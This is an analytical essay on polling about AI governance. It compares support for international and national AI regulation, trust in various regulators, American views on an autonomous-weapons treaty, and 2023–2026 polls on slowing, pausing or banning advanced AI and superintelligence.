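
Support for international law is much higher when people don't have to choose. For the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), researchers asked people in 47 countries whether they agreed that each of five bodies or arrangements should regulate AI. The survey began in November 2024 and included more than 48,000 people, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

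| AI should be regulated by... | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 14% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 15% |

International law had the most support in most countries, and its support ranged from 60% to 86% across all of them, including China and the United States. This is consistent with the experiment, because a Chinese respondent could support both international law and regulation by their own government, then prefer the national version when forced to choose. At least 45% of respondents must have supported both, since the two shares add up to 145%.

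The numbers also probably include some people who agree with almost any statement. In India, only 48% of respondents agreed that AI needs regulation, the lowest share in the study, but at least 60% agreed that international law should regulate it. So at least 12% of Indian respondents agreed that international law should regulate AI without agreeing that AI needs regulation. A few may have meant that any regulation should be international, but others were probably just agreeing with the statement they were shown.

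The results are close to those of the October 2022 survey, which didn't offer international law as an option. International law came first when it was added, which is some evidence that people value it, though it led national government by only 7 points. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that people may recognise that AI platforms operate across borders and often belong to foreign companies. However, many respondents can't have been comparing existing laws, because 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country.

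### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Survey questions about trust show which governments people would want behind international rules. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

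Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that in the median country, 55% trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI. In its *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, the median was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A median of 60% distrusted China, and 48% distrusted the United States. When it comes to regulating AI, people elsewhere therefore trust the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an agreement on advanced AI, less than they trust the EU or their own country.

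The EU is the only international body in Pew's list, and trust in it to regulate AI was surprisingly high outside its borders. A median of 48% trusted it in non-member countries, compared with 54% in member states. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, 44% trusted the US and only 13% trusted China. But someone can trust the EU to regulate AI well in Europe without wanting it to write rules for everyone else.

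Distrust of national governments doesn't explain the results of the seven-country experiment. Indians, Germans and South Africans preferred international rules even though most trusted their own country to regulate AI. The share was 89% in India, the highest in Pew's survey, and about two-thirds or more in Germany and South Africa. Americans had much less trust in their own country and no clear preference for international rules. Perhaps people who trust their government also trust it to negotiate a good agreement, but with so few countries, the pattern could also be chance. Distrust may still lead people to want international rules in Greece, where only 22% trusted their own country to regulate AI and about 40% trusted the EU.

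China doesn't fit that explanation. In the Melbourne study, most Chinese respondents were at least moderately confident that their government would develop and use AI in the public interest, and more than 90% were as confident in big technology companies. Yet Chinese participants in the experiment preferred national rules. Most of the evidence here on Chinese opinion comes from these two studies, both online surveys from before 2026.

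Trust figures depend heavily on the question. In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, reports that 54% did on average, with 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. Ipsos's figures were lower than Pew's in the United States, where Pew found 44%, and also in India, at 65%, and Germany, at 49%. Some people may trust their country's institutions more than the government of the day, which would raise Pew's numbers. Both surveys still put India well above Germany, and Germany above the United States.

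People also show national loyalty as consumers. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a 2026 report. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted AI models from their own country most, and more than three-quarters considered it important to keep their data inside their country. These preferences are compatible with international safety rules, since a country could sign a treaty on dangerous AI and still keep its citizens' data at home.

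### Regulation at home, even at a cost

In late 2025, YouGov asked people in a group of Western countries a more demanding question about regulation. They were asked whether governments should regulate AI effectively "even if this slows down the development of AI", or whether companies should be free to develop it with less regulation. English, Posthofen and colleagues, who wrote up the results for YouGov, found majorities for regulation in every country. Support was 78% in Great Britain, 71% in the United States, 59% in Germany and 55% in Romania. No more than 20% in any country preferred letting companies develop AI with less regulation.

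This supports the safety result of the seven-country experiment, but the question didn't specify whether regulation would be national or international. A Briton who wants "governments" to regulate could mean the British government, a group of allied governments or all governments together.

The wording of the question matters here as well. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, also in the Stanford HAI report, 58% thought advancing science and medicine through AI innovation was more important, while 41% chose protecting affected industries through regulation. The benefits of innovation were clearer in this question than in the other two, and regulation was meant to protect industries rather than people.

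YouGov also asked Europeans, Canadians and Australians whether their own authorities should enforce rules on big technology companies at the risk of angering President Trump, or relax them to improve relations. More people preferred enforcement in every country, by 75% to 9% in Great Britain and by 43% to 29% in Romania. English and colleagues think Trump's unpopularity explains a significant part of this. Still, the result shows that many people who like international cooperation would not relax their own rules to improve relations with the US government.

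## Why do people favour or resist international oversight?

People seem to support international action on AI when they want what it would achieve and can accept sharing some national control. Trust in the United Nations appears to matter much less. Some of the evidence comes from a University of Maryland survey in which Americans rated specific arguments for and against a treaty, though people can find an argument convincing even if it isn't the reason for their opinion. The rest is inferred from studies by Sargent and colleagues at RAND and by Lundgren and Tallberg, which looked at which other opinions correlate with a preference for international governance. These correlations don't show that one opinion causes the other.

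### The arguments on each side

Advocates of international oversight argue that national laws are not enough because AI crosses borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others, so a strict law in one place leaves people exposed to harms from elsewhere. Sargent and colleagues summarise the further argument that countries competing for investment and talent may weaken their safeguards in a "race to the bottom". If many countries adopt the same minimum standards, developers gain little by moving.

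Advocates also worry that a single company or government with far more capable AI than anyone else might dominate the rest economically or militarily. National regulation would still leave that power with one state. Countries could deal with cross-border harms and the race to the bottom by passing matching national laws, but to share power they would need a joint organisation. Sargent and colleagues describe two proposals for one. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could keep a register of approved operators and inspect the facilities where they train models. A "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, could run the most advanced systems itself, funded by its member states.

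Opponents object that voters can't hold an international body to account. They can vote out a government that regulates AI badly, but not the head of a UN agency, who answers to many governments, some of them unelected. People who value sovereignty have the more basic objection that a nation should make its own laws, even if an international body might make better ones. Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of "globalist" regulation fits this view. Opponents also consider treaties too slow for a technology that changes within months. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, for example, and had not agreed on a treaty by the time of the Maryland survey in 2025. Opponents also worry that rivals may cheat and get ahead of the countries that keep their promises.

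Designing a body that meets all of these objections is hard. A veto for every country would protect sovereignty but slow decisions further. A body strong enough to catch cheating would have to inspect sites on its members' territory, which defenders of sovereignty dislike.

### What Americans found convincing

The Maryland survey is the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. The university's School of Public Policy ran it online from 30 July to 7 August 2025 with 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. Respondents read background information and rated arguments from both sides before giving their verdict. The results therefore show what people think after a short briefing, which may differ from what they would say in an ordinary poll.

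The only international proposal was a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire without a human decision. Weapons could still use AI to find and lock onto a target, but a person would have to decide to shoot. A UN agency would enforce the ban and inspect members' weapons. The treaty would require much more of countries than the international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

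Respondents rated four arguments, in this order:

| Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For:** weapons outside human control are too risky, and a swarm of drones could kill thousands of civilians | 48% | 81% | 81% | 83% | 75% |
| **Against:** AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and those who reject or violate the treaty would gain an advantage | 22% | 60% | 65% | 58% | 52% |
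| **Against:** existing treaties already prohibit weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately | 24% | 64% | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| **For:** nobody can know how well these weapons work until they are in battle, where they may malfunction or an enemy may hack them | 34% | 74% | 78% | 75% | 64% |

*The party columns give the share who found the argument very or somewhat convincing.*

In the end, 74% favoured the treaty and 26% opposed it. Support was 75% among Republicans, 77% among Democrats and 63% among independents. The Program for Public Consultation reports these results in *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and describes the support as an "overwhelming bipartisan majority".

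The lower support among independents probably has little to do with the UN, because they were also less keen on domestic rules. For example, 63% of them favoured mandatory testing of AI programs that make important decisions about people, compared with more than 80% of Republicans and Democrats. Independents had also heard less about AI and found the arguments on both sides less convincing than supporters of either party did.

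Many people found both sides convincing. At least 41% of respondents must have found both the first argument for the treaty and the first argument against it convincing, since the two shares add up to 141%. At least 34% found that argument against the treaty convincing and favoured the treaty anyway. The "very convincing" column separates the two sides better, because people who are just being agreeable are less likely to choose the strongest answer. The argument about the danger of the weapons was very convincing to about twice as many people as either objection.

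However, neither argument for the treaty is a reason to make the rule international. Both are objections to the weapons, and someone who accepted them could equally want Congress to ban the weapons at home. The arguments against the treaty don't cover sovereignty, accountability or slow decisions. Their only point about international politics concerns countries that reject or violate the treaty, and it appears in the same argument as claims about accuracy and soldiers' safety, so we can't tell which of these persuaded people.

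The presentation may also have increased support for the treaty. Supporters' arguments came first and last. Just before the final question, respondents read that "the US is actively working with other nations" on the treaty, which some may have taken as a description of current policy. The US government had so far opposed the UN Secretary-General's call for a ban, according to Government Technology. The questionnaire also didn't mention that the United States has been developing such weapons since 2023, so respondents may not have realised what their country would be giving up.

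The same survey suggests how Americans might respond to the missing objections, because it included similar ones about their own government. Its most convincing argument against regulation, accepted by 69%, was that mandatory testing would give federal bureaucrats too much power and let them insert their own biases, and 64% accepted that the private sector can respond to risks faster than the government. Yet 79% favoured the testing rule. Steven Kull, who directs the program, said in a University of Maryland statement that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. The same may be true of the treaty, although concerns about power and slowness could well be greater for a UN agency, over which American voters have less control.

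Support for the treaty was similar to support for the five domestic proposals, which ranged from 74% to 80%. The comparison is loose because the proposals deal with different problems, but it gives no sign that people oppose a rule because a UN agency would enforce it.

The Program for Public Consultation ran an earlier survey, apparently in 2024, that dealt more directly with advanced AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that registered voters favoured an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. According to The Fulcrum, what appears to be the same survey found 81% support for the weapons treaty, including 77% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats. The drop to 74% in 2025 may be partly because the later sample included adults who weren't registered to vote. Democrats' support fell by 8 points and Republicans' by only 2, so some Democrats may also have become less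 enthusiastic about a treaty that the Trump administration would negotiate.

### Monitoring, China and the choice of institution

In its 2025 survey, RAND asked people whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Sargent and colleagues then used a regression to find which other answers predicted that choice. For each institution, they estimated how the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" change when a respondent rates one item a point higher on a ten-point scale, with the respondent's other ratings, age, income and sex held constant.

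For multinational partnerships, the estimate for the importance of monitoring advanced AI is 0.208. This is on a logarithmic scale, so the effect of a five-point difference is

$$e^{5 \times 0.208} \approx 2.8$$

Suppose people who rate monitoring 5 out of 10 choose a multinational partnership half as often as "none of the above". Otherwise similar people who rate it 10 would then choose the partnership about 1.4 times as often as "none of the above".

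The table shows how much a rating five points higher multiplies the odds of each choice. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Choice, compared with "none of the above" | Monitoring is important | Concern about Chinese leadership in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | × 2.8 | × 0.8* |
| US government | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| Public-private partnership | × 1.1* | × 1.2* |
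| Private firms | × 0.6 | × 1.7 |

People who care more about monitoring lean most towards multinational partnerships, less strongly towards the US government, and away from private firms. Sargent and colleagues suggest that people see multinational partnerships as particularly well suited to robust oversight. This is more plausible because the monitoring question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of possible monitors, so it didn't steer people towards an international answer.

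Party affiliation could also explain both opinions. Democrats are keener than Republicans on regulating AI and on coordinating with other countries. The regression didn't include party, so some of the apparent effect of monitoring could be a difference between Democrats and Republicans.

People who worry more about Chinese leadership in AI lean towards the US government and private firms. Sargent and colleagues found earlier that this worry doesn't depend on how familiar people are with AI, so they think it reflects the broader rivalry between the two countries. They suggest that this rivalry may have to ease before Americans will accept governance by non-US institutions. I think this goes a little too far. Worried respondents were much more likely to choose an American institution, but the regression showed no clear sign that they were less likely to choose a multinational partnership over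 "none of the above". Some may also have taken "multinational partnership" to mean the United States and its allies.

At least half of Americans rated both monitoring and their concern about China at 6 or more out of 10, since 78% did so for monitoring and 72% for China. Many people therefore have one opinion that fits multinational oversight and another that fits American control. Which opinion influences them more may depend on what a question or news story brings to mind.

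### National sovereignty and trust in the UN

Before their seven-country experiment began, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether their country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. People who agreed then chose international AI rules clearly more often than national ones, but this preference almost disappeared among people who disagreed. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered this prediction in advance.

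The result is not very surprising, because the two questions are so similar. It is mainly useful for showing that people don't treat AI as a special case. Many apparently had no settled opinion on who should write rules for facial recognition or call-centre software, so they fell back on their general views about international cooperation. The comparison also pools all seven countries. Brazilians and Indians were relatively internationalist and also preferred international rules, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between countries.

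People who put sovereignty first didn't strongly prefer national rules either, perhaps because they were never told in the experiment that international rules would override their own government. When the loss of national control is explicit, support seems to fall, as it did in Fathom's survey on a coordinated slowdown.

The same explanation could account for why Democrats and Republicans disagreed clearly when Fox News asked about coordinating AI regulation with other countries, but were only 2 points apart on the weapons treaty in the Maryland survey. Fox asked about cooperation as a principle and offered independence as the alternative. The Maryland question was about a particular weapon, and people who dislike cooperation in principle can still want to ban that weapon.

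Confidence in the UN made less difference. Lundgren and Tallberg split respondents into two halves by their confidence in the UN, and the more confident half preferred international rules only slightly more strongly. They hadn't planned this test in advance and describe it as exploratory. It is also a weak test of whether people would accept a UN regulator, because the proposals didn't mention the UN.

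General worry about AI doesn't seem to explain why people favour or resist international oversight either. People who saw AI as a risk were much more likely to choose safety over innovation, but their views on national and international rules differed less from everyone else's. Left-right ideology made no clear difference.

Income and education are linked to support for international oversight in the United States, but probably not because better-off Americans are more internationalist. In the RAND survey, people in households earning $50,000 or more had over twice the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, compared with those earning under $25,000. In the Maryland survey, 81% of people earning over $150,000 favoured the weapons treaty, compared with 66% of those earning under $30,000, but the gap was also 15 points for mandatory domestic testing. Richer Americans may be more willing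 to back regulation of any kind, or to name an institution they trust. This would fit the seven-country experiment, where people had to choose between national and international rules, and respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs were not clearly more likely than others to choose international ones.

### Trust in international bodies, or distrust of the alternatives?

Americans might also favour international oversight because they trust companies and their own government even less. Distrust of companies is widespread. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of adults trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. This covers all businesses that use AI, not only those that develop it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 5% believed that the people or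 organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 47% believed they did not, and 46% didn't know enough to say.

In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% thought it had done too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities in both parties said "too little" (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans). These answers are critical of the government, but they don't measure trust in it, and people who wanted to bypass their government would have little reason to ask it to do more.

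None of the three organisations reported a trust rating for an international body. The closest 2026 evidence is the Navigator poll, where an international organisation did no better than the AI companies and far worse than independent experts. If distrust of companies and government were driving people towards international bodies, we would expect the international organisation to have done better.

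The seven-country data allow a more direct check. If people became internationalist because they distrusted their own government, internationalism and trust in government should be negatively correlated. Lundgren and Tallberg found practically no correlation (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation with trust in technology companies was 0.15, so people who trusted the companies were, if anything, slightly more willing to cooperate internationally. These figures combine all seven countries, so the pattern among Americans could be different.

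Trust in government and trust in technology companies were correlated (0.44), so people who distrust one tend to distrust the other. Some of them probably also distrust the UN, and may be more likely to choose "none of the above" than an international regulator.

Young Americans may distrust companies without favouring international oversight. According to Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and 41% had no trust at all. In the RAND survey, the youngest generation was much less likely than older ones to choose private firms. But Americans born before 1980 also had about 1.7 times the youngest generation's odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

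Distrust of companies is therefore a better explanation for why Americans want AI regulated than for why some of them want the regulator to be international. Trust in international bodies isn't a good explanation either, since 74% of Maryland's respondents supported a treaty that a UN agency would enforce, while only 21% of Navigator's named an international organisation among their most trusted regulators. Maryland's respondents were deciding whether to ban a frightening weapon, and the proposal included the UN agency, whereas Navigator's had no particular rule to consider and could choose a body closer to home. People might likewise support an international regulator for advanced AI without especially trusting it, as long as they want the rule it would enforce.

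## How many people want AI development slowed, paused or banned?

In 2026, about two-thirds of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and those who wanted it slowed far outnumbered those who didn't. About half of people in the United States, Canada and four European countries wanted a pause. Very few Americans wanted AI development to stop completely, but more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. These figures come from different questions, so the differences between them don't measure how much support falls as the proposed restrictions get stricter.

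### Is AI developing too fast?

In three 2026 polls, between 63% and 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center found 63% in a February survey of 5,119 adults (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026; sample size from Pew's main report). YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May in a poll for The Economist. In late September, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults found 64%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

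| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65%* | 22% | 1% | 12%* | 74%* |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

*An asterisk marks an estimate based on the results for each party.*

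The two YouGov polls show why the first column is misleading. The share saying "too fast" seems to have dropped by about 6 points in three weeks, probably because the first poll didn't count unsure people. Its answers add up to 100%, while about 12% of respondents in the second poll had no opinion. The share saying "about right" also dropped, from 27% to 22%, but it would have risen if people had simply become more relaxed about the pace.

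The last column corrects for this by leaving out unsure people. This works only if they would have split like everyone else had the pollster pressed them, and they might not have. Among Americans with an opinion, between 71% and 75% thought AI was moving too fast before the summer, and 65% thought so in September.

AP-NORC also worded its question slightly differently, asking about AI technology "in the U.S." That phrase may have made some people compare the country with its rivals, which could explain why 8% chose "too slow" when hardly anyone did in the other polls.

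### Slowing AI down

In a four-day poll for Reuters that ended on 20 September 2026, Ipsos asked 1,277 American adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said it would be good and 13% said it would be bad, a ratio of about four to one. The remaining 32% weren't sure or didn't answer. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the margin of error as 3 points, so a majority of all American adults probably favoured slowing.

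The question did not specify who would slow AI down or how. The heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown that month, and 69% of respondents said they had followed news of those calls. Some respondents may have supported a voluntary slowdown by the companies, and others may have wanted a law.

The 55% could include people who want to stop AI development altogether, since they would probably also call slowing it a good thing, but there don't seem to be many of them. YouGov asked 2,051 adults about the pace of AI for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted a complete stop.

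Many Americans wanted AI development slowed even before the alarming events of 2026. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, had YouGov ask 1,001 Americans whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow down and 8% wanted to speed up. This lead isn't directly comparable to the smaller one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, because the two questions offered different alternatives to slowing down. Someone happy with the current pace could tell Ipsos that a slowdown would be bad, but had no reason to tell YouGov that AI should go faster.

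Two polls from 2025 found even larger majorities, but both probably exaggerate the demand for a slowdown. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports on a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. The poll had no option for respondents who wanted fast development without the mistakes. In December, Balara reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, but that poll mainly measured support for care rather than for a slowdown.

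### A pause has more supporters than opponents, but rarely a majority

The best international evidence comes from a poll that Public First ran online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It covered the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country and a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents chose between two positions:

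- AI is already good enough, so its further development should pause to reduce the risks.
- Development should continue because it could bring significant benefits.

The share who chose the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK. Between 31% and 40% chose to continue.

Some news sites reported this as a majority. Digi24, a Romanian news site, wrote that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted to suspend AI development, although the same article gives a figure of 45% for Germany. The Greek article *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (topontiki.gr, 2026) correctly describes the results as relative majorities, meaning that more people chose a pause than chose to continue. The figure passed 50% only in the UK, and by less than a percentage point, so even there we can't be sure that most people wanted a pause.

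The pause's lead over continuing is much more certain. The lowest share for a pause in any country was about 5 points above the highest share for continuing in any country, so the pause led by at least 5 points or so in every country. That is more than the margin of error on a lead in a sample of this size, which is about 4 points.

It would also be wrong to conclude that half of these people rejected a pause, because many of them didn't know. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the full American results, from 2,064 adults:

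| | Pause | Continue | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 48% | 31% | 22% |
| Voted for Trump in 2024 | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Voted for Harris in 2024 | 58% | 28% | 13% |

Among Americans who chose a side, 61% wanted a pause. The undecided were concentrated among people who had voted for neither candidate, most of whom presumably hadn't voted at all. If Trump voters, Harris voters and everyone else each made up about a third of the sample, about 37% of that last group must have answered "don't know":

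$$3 \times 22 - 16 - 13 = 37$$

This helps explain why polls of voters often show stronger views than polls of all adults. However, support for a pause averages about 51% among Trump and Harris voters, so leaving out the other adults would have raised the result by just 3 points.

Other pollsters have found clear majorities for a pause when they described it differently. In the poll Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025, 64% of 2,000 US adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development, depending on how it framed the question, and 19% to 23% opposed one.

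The figures of about 60% in 2023 and 48% in 2026 don't necessarily show a fall in support, because the Politico question was harder to agree with. It contrasted the benefits of further development with the risks, and people who chose a pause also had to accept that today's AI is good enough. Someone with an illness that AI might help to cure could want a pause on dangerous systems and still reject that statement. The 2025 question applied only to advanced AI and described a pause that would end once the technology was proven safe. Both people who expected that proof within a year and people who thought it would never come could support such a pause.

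### Banning superintelligence

In the 2025 poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI (roughly, superintelligence) until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For expert-level AI, 57% gave one of these two answers. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind of AI as quickly as possible.

The Future of Life Institute calls the result for superhuman AI a "strong consensus", which somewhat overstates 64% support. The combined figure also mixes a permanent ban with a temporary one. For expert-level AI, 17% wanted a permanent ban and 40% wanted a halt until developers could prove that the technology was safe and controllable. A company that thinks it can provide such proof might support the halt but would have to oppose the permanent ban.

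The respondents had read short descriptions of both kinds of AI and answered questions about their benefits and risks. Their answers were therefore probably better informed, but may differ from what people would say without preparation. Many seem not to have expected to get what they asked for. About half thought developers would build advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", and the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports in its executive summary that Americans wanted strong safeguards even though they saw development as inevitable.

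In a September 2026 poll, 68% of US voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). That is 20 points more than chose a pause in the Politico poll a few days later, although the bill demands more than a pause. Part of the reason may be that voters who mainly wanted to ban superintelligence could support the bill and accept the pause. The poll therefore doesn't show how many would support either measure alone.

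Opposition to superintelligence was still widespread in late October. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll, published four days before the midterm elections, in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The pollster appears to have been Bryson Gillette again, but the question differed from the 2025 one. It was specifically about companies, so some opponents might accept superintelligence from a public or international laboratory. After Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", a few voters may also have been thinking of AI in general.

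There is less evidence from outside the United States on support for bans. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, a commentary on a survey in nine countries, concludes that people use AI, see its benefits and want rules for it, not bans. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the American results, because people can oppose banning the AI they use and still support a ban on superintelligence.

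### How much support falls as the demand gets harder

Polls are usually ranked from the mildest demand to the strongest to show that support falls as demands get stronger. In the United States in September 2026, 64% said AI development was "too fast", 55% supported slowing it, 48% supported a pause, and 68% supported a bill with both a pause and a ban. Support falls across the first three figures, but the fourth is the highest. The fall could partly reflect differences in how the polls handled people without an opinion. The AP-NORC answers left little room for them, while 32% gave no view in the Reuters poll and 22% didn't know in the Politico poll.

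Comparing answers within a single poll is safer. In the 2025 poll, 73% supported slow and heavily regulated development, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and 17% wanted a permanent ban on expert-level AI. Support for a pause was 9 points lower than support for slow development. Respondents could support both, and at least 37% must have done so.

The drop to 17% is much larger, partly because the permanent ban was one of several answers on expert-level AI, so the 17% counts only people who preferred it to the other options. Others might have accepted a ban if the only alternative had been to continue as before. But the CBS poll also found wide support for slowing AI development and very little for stopping it completely. Americans seem fairly willing to accept even a full halt that could later be lifted, but much less willing to give up the technology permanently.

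Support also depends on the kind of AI. The same respondents were 7 points more likely to want a halt or a ban for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. A poll about halting "AI" in general might find less support than for either, because the halt would seem to include tools that people already use.

### Parties, ages and countries

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, and the difference was much larger in September 2026 than in May. According to YouGov, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so at the end of May. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did. The next table leaves out people who were unsure in the second poll so that all three are comparable.

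| Say AI is moving too fast | Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AP-NORC, 24–28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77% | 77% | 76% |
| Republicans | 68% | 69% | 54% |

Democrats' opinions barely differ between the polls, so the overall figure is lower in September mostly because of Republicans. Sampling error alone probably can't explain the Republicans' drop of about 14 points, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points even if each poll included only 400 Republicans.

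President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may explain the drop. Republicans who had never thought much about the pace of AI may have learned that worrying about it was now their opponents' position. But the drop might also come from the change of pollster. YouGov's respondents volunteered online, while AP-NORC recruited its panel at random, and pollsters differ in how they count independents who lean towards a party.

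Other September polls differ on how partisan the issue had become. In the Politico poll, Harris voters were 14 points more likely than Trump voters to want a pause. Trump voters favored a pause by 4 points, which is less than the likely margin of error for a group of that size, so they were close to evenly split. But CBS News found that views on the speed of AI didn't closely follow party or age. Digi24 reported that wariness about rapid development mostly crossed party lines in Europe and Canada.

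The age differences are even less consistent. Older people seemed more cautious in two polls. In the 2025 Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slow and careful development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. In YouGov's late-May poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over in the September AP-NORC poll.

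These results may be partly compatible. Most adults between 30 and 45 are millennials, the generation least keen on slowing down in the Harris poll. Their answers could make under-45s as a group look unconcerned even if people in their twenties were worried. Young people may also have changed their minds. In the October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over, according to The Pulse of NH. That question wasn't about speed, though, and somebody could think so mainly because of what AI is already doing.

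Countries differ modestly in the Politico poll. The gap of about 6 points between the UK and Germany is larger than its margin of error of about 3 points, but the British and American results are too close to rank. These three countries came in the same order in YouGov's late-2025 question about regulating AI even if this slows its development. All six countries in the Politico poll are rich Western democracies, so it can't show whether people in China, India or Brazil would want a pause.

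### Did the summer of 2026 change people's minds?

The polls show little sign that the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the warnings that followed, made many more people want to slow AI down.

The pace question is the best available test because pollsters asked it both before and after July. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was moving too fast. If those who weren't sure had been forced to choose, the figure could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%. AP-NORC's 64% in September is near the bottom of that range. Allowing for sampling error, the share is very unlikely to have risen by more than about 4 points, unless the difference in wording between the polls hid a larger increase.

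Ipsos has asked Americans the same question about AI's effect on society since March 2026. The share who said the effect was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far, according to The Straits Times. A 3-point rise between two polls of this size could be due to chance. It is also weak evidence of how the break-in affected opinion, because the break-in was already public before the August poll.

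A large change in opinion may have been unlikely because so many people were already worried. The AI Policy Institute found 72% in favour of slowing AI development in 2023, so most people who heard about the break-in would already have held that view. The summer may also have pushed people in opposite directions, as some became more worried and some Republicans followed Trump. Either way, average opinion would move little, even if many people came to care more about the issue.

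We know less about whether people who already thought AI was moving too fast began to support stronger measures. The Politico poll came two months after the break-in and a day after Amodei's essay calling on companies to slow down, and there is no earlier poll with the same question. There are also no earlier polls to compare with the bill's 68% or the opposition to superintelligence in October. All of these polls predate Anthropic's 30 November announcement of a training delay.

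Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, expects support for a pause to fade as people gain experience with AI. He told Politico, as quoted by Digi24, that its poll fits the pattern of a classic technology panic, in which people see few harms today but fear the future. He points out that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI.

Generation Z adults in the US have become more negative about AI even as they have adopted it, according to research by Gallup and its partners, though using AI may make some people more positive about it. Daily use may also reassure people about chatbots without changing their minds about how quickly companies should build something more powerful.

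## Do AI experts want the same things as the public?

AI researchers and the public seem closer on who should govern advanced AI than on how fast it should develop. In October 2023, majorities of both US voters and AI experts chose the answer that combined treaties, international bodies and NGOs, but the experts were less inclined to slow AI down. In a larger survey from December 2024, as many researchers wanted faster progress as slower, while Americans who want AI slowed have far outnumbered those who don't since at least 2023. Even so, about half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

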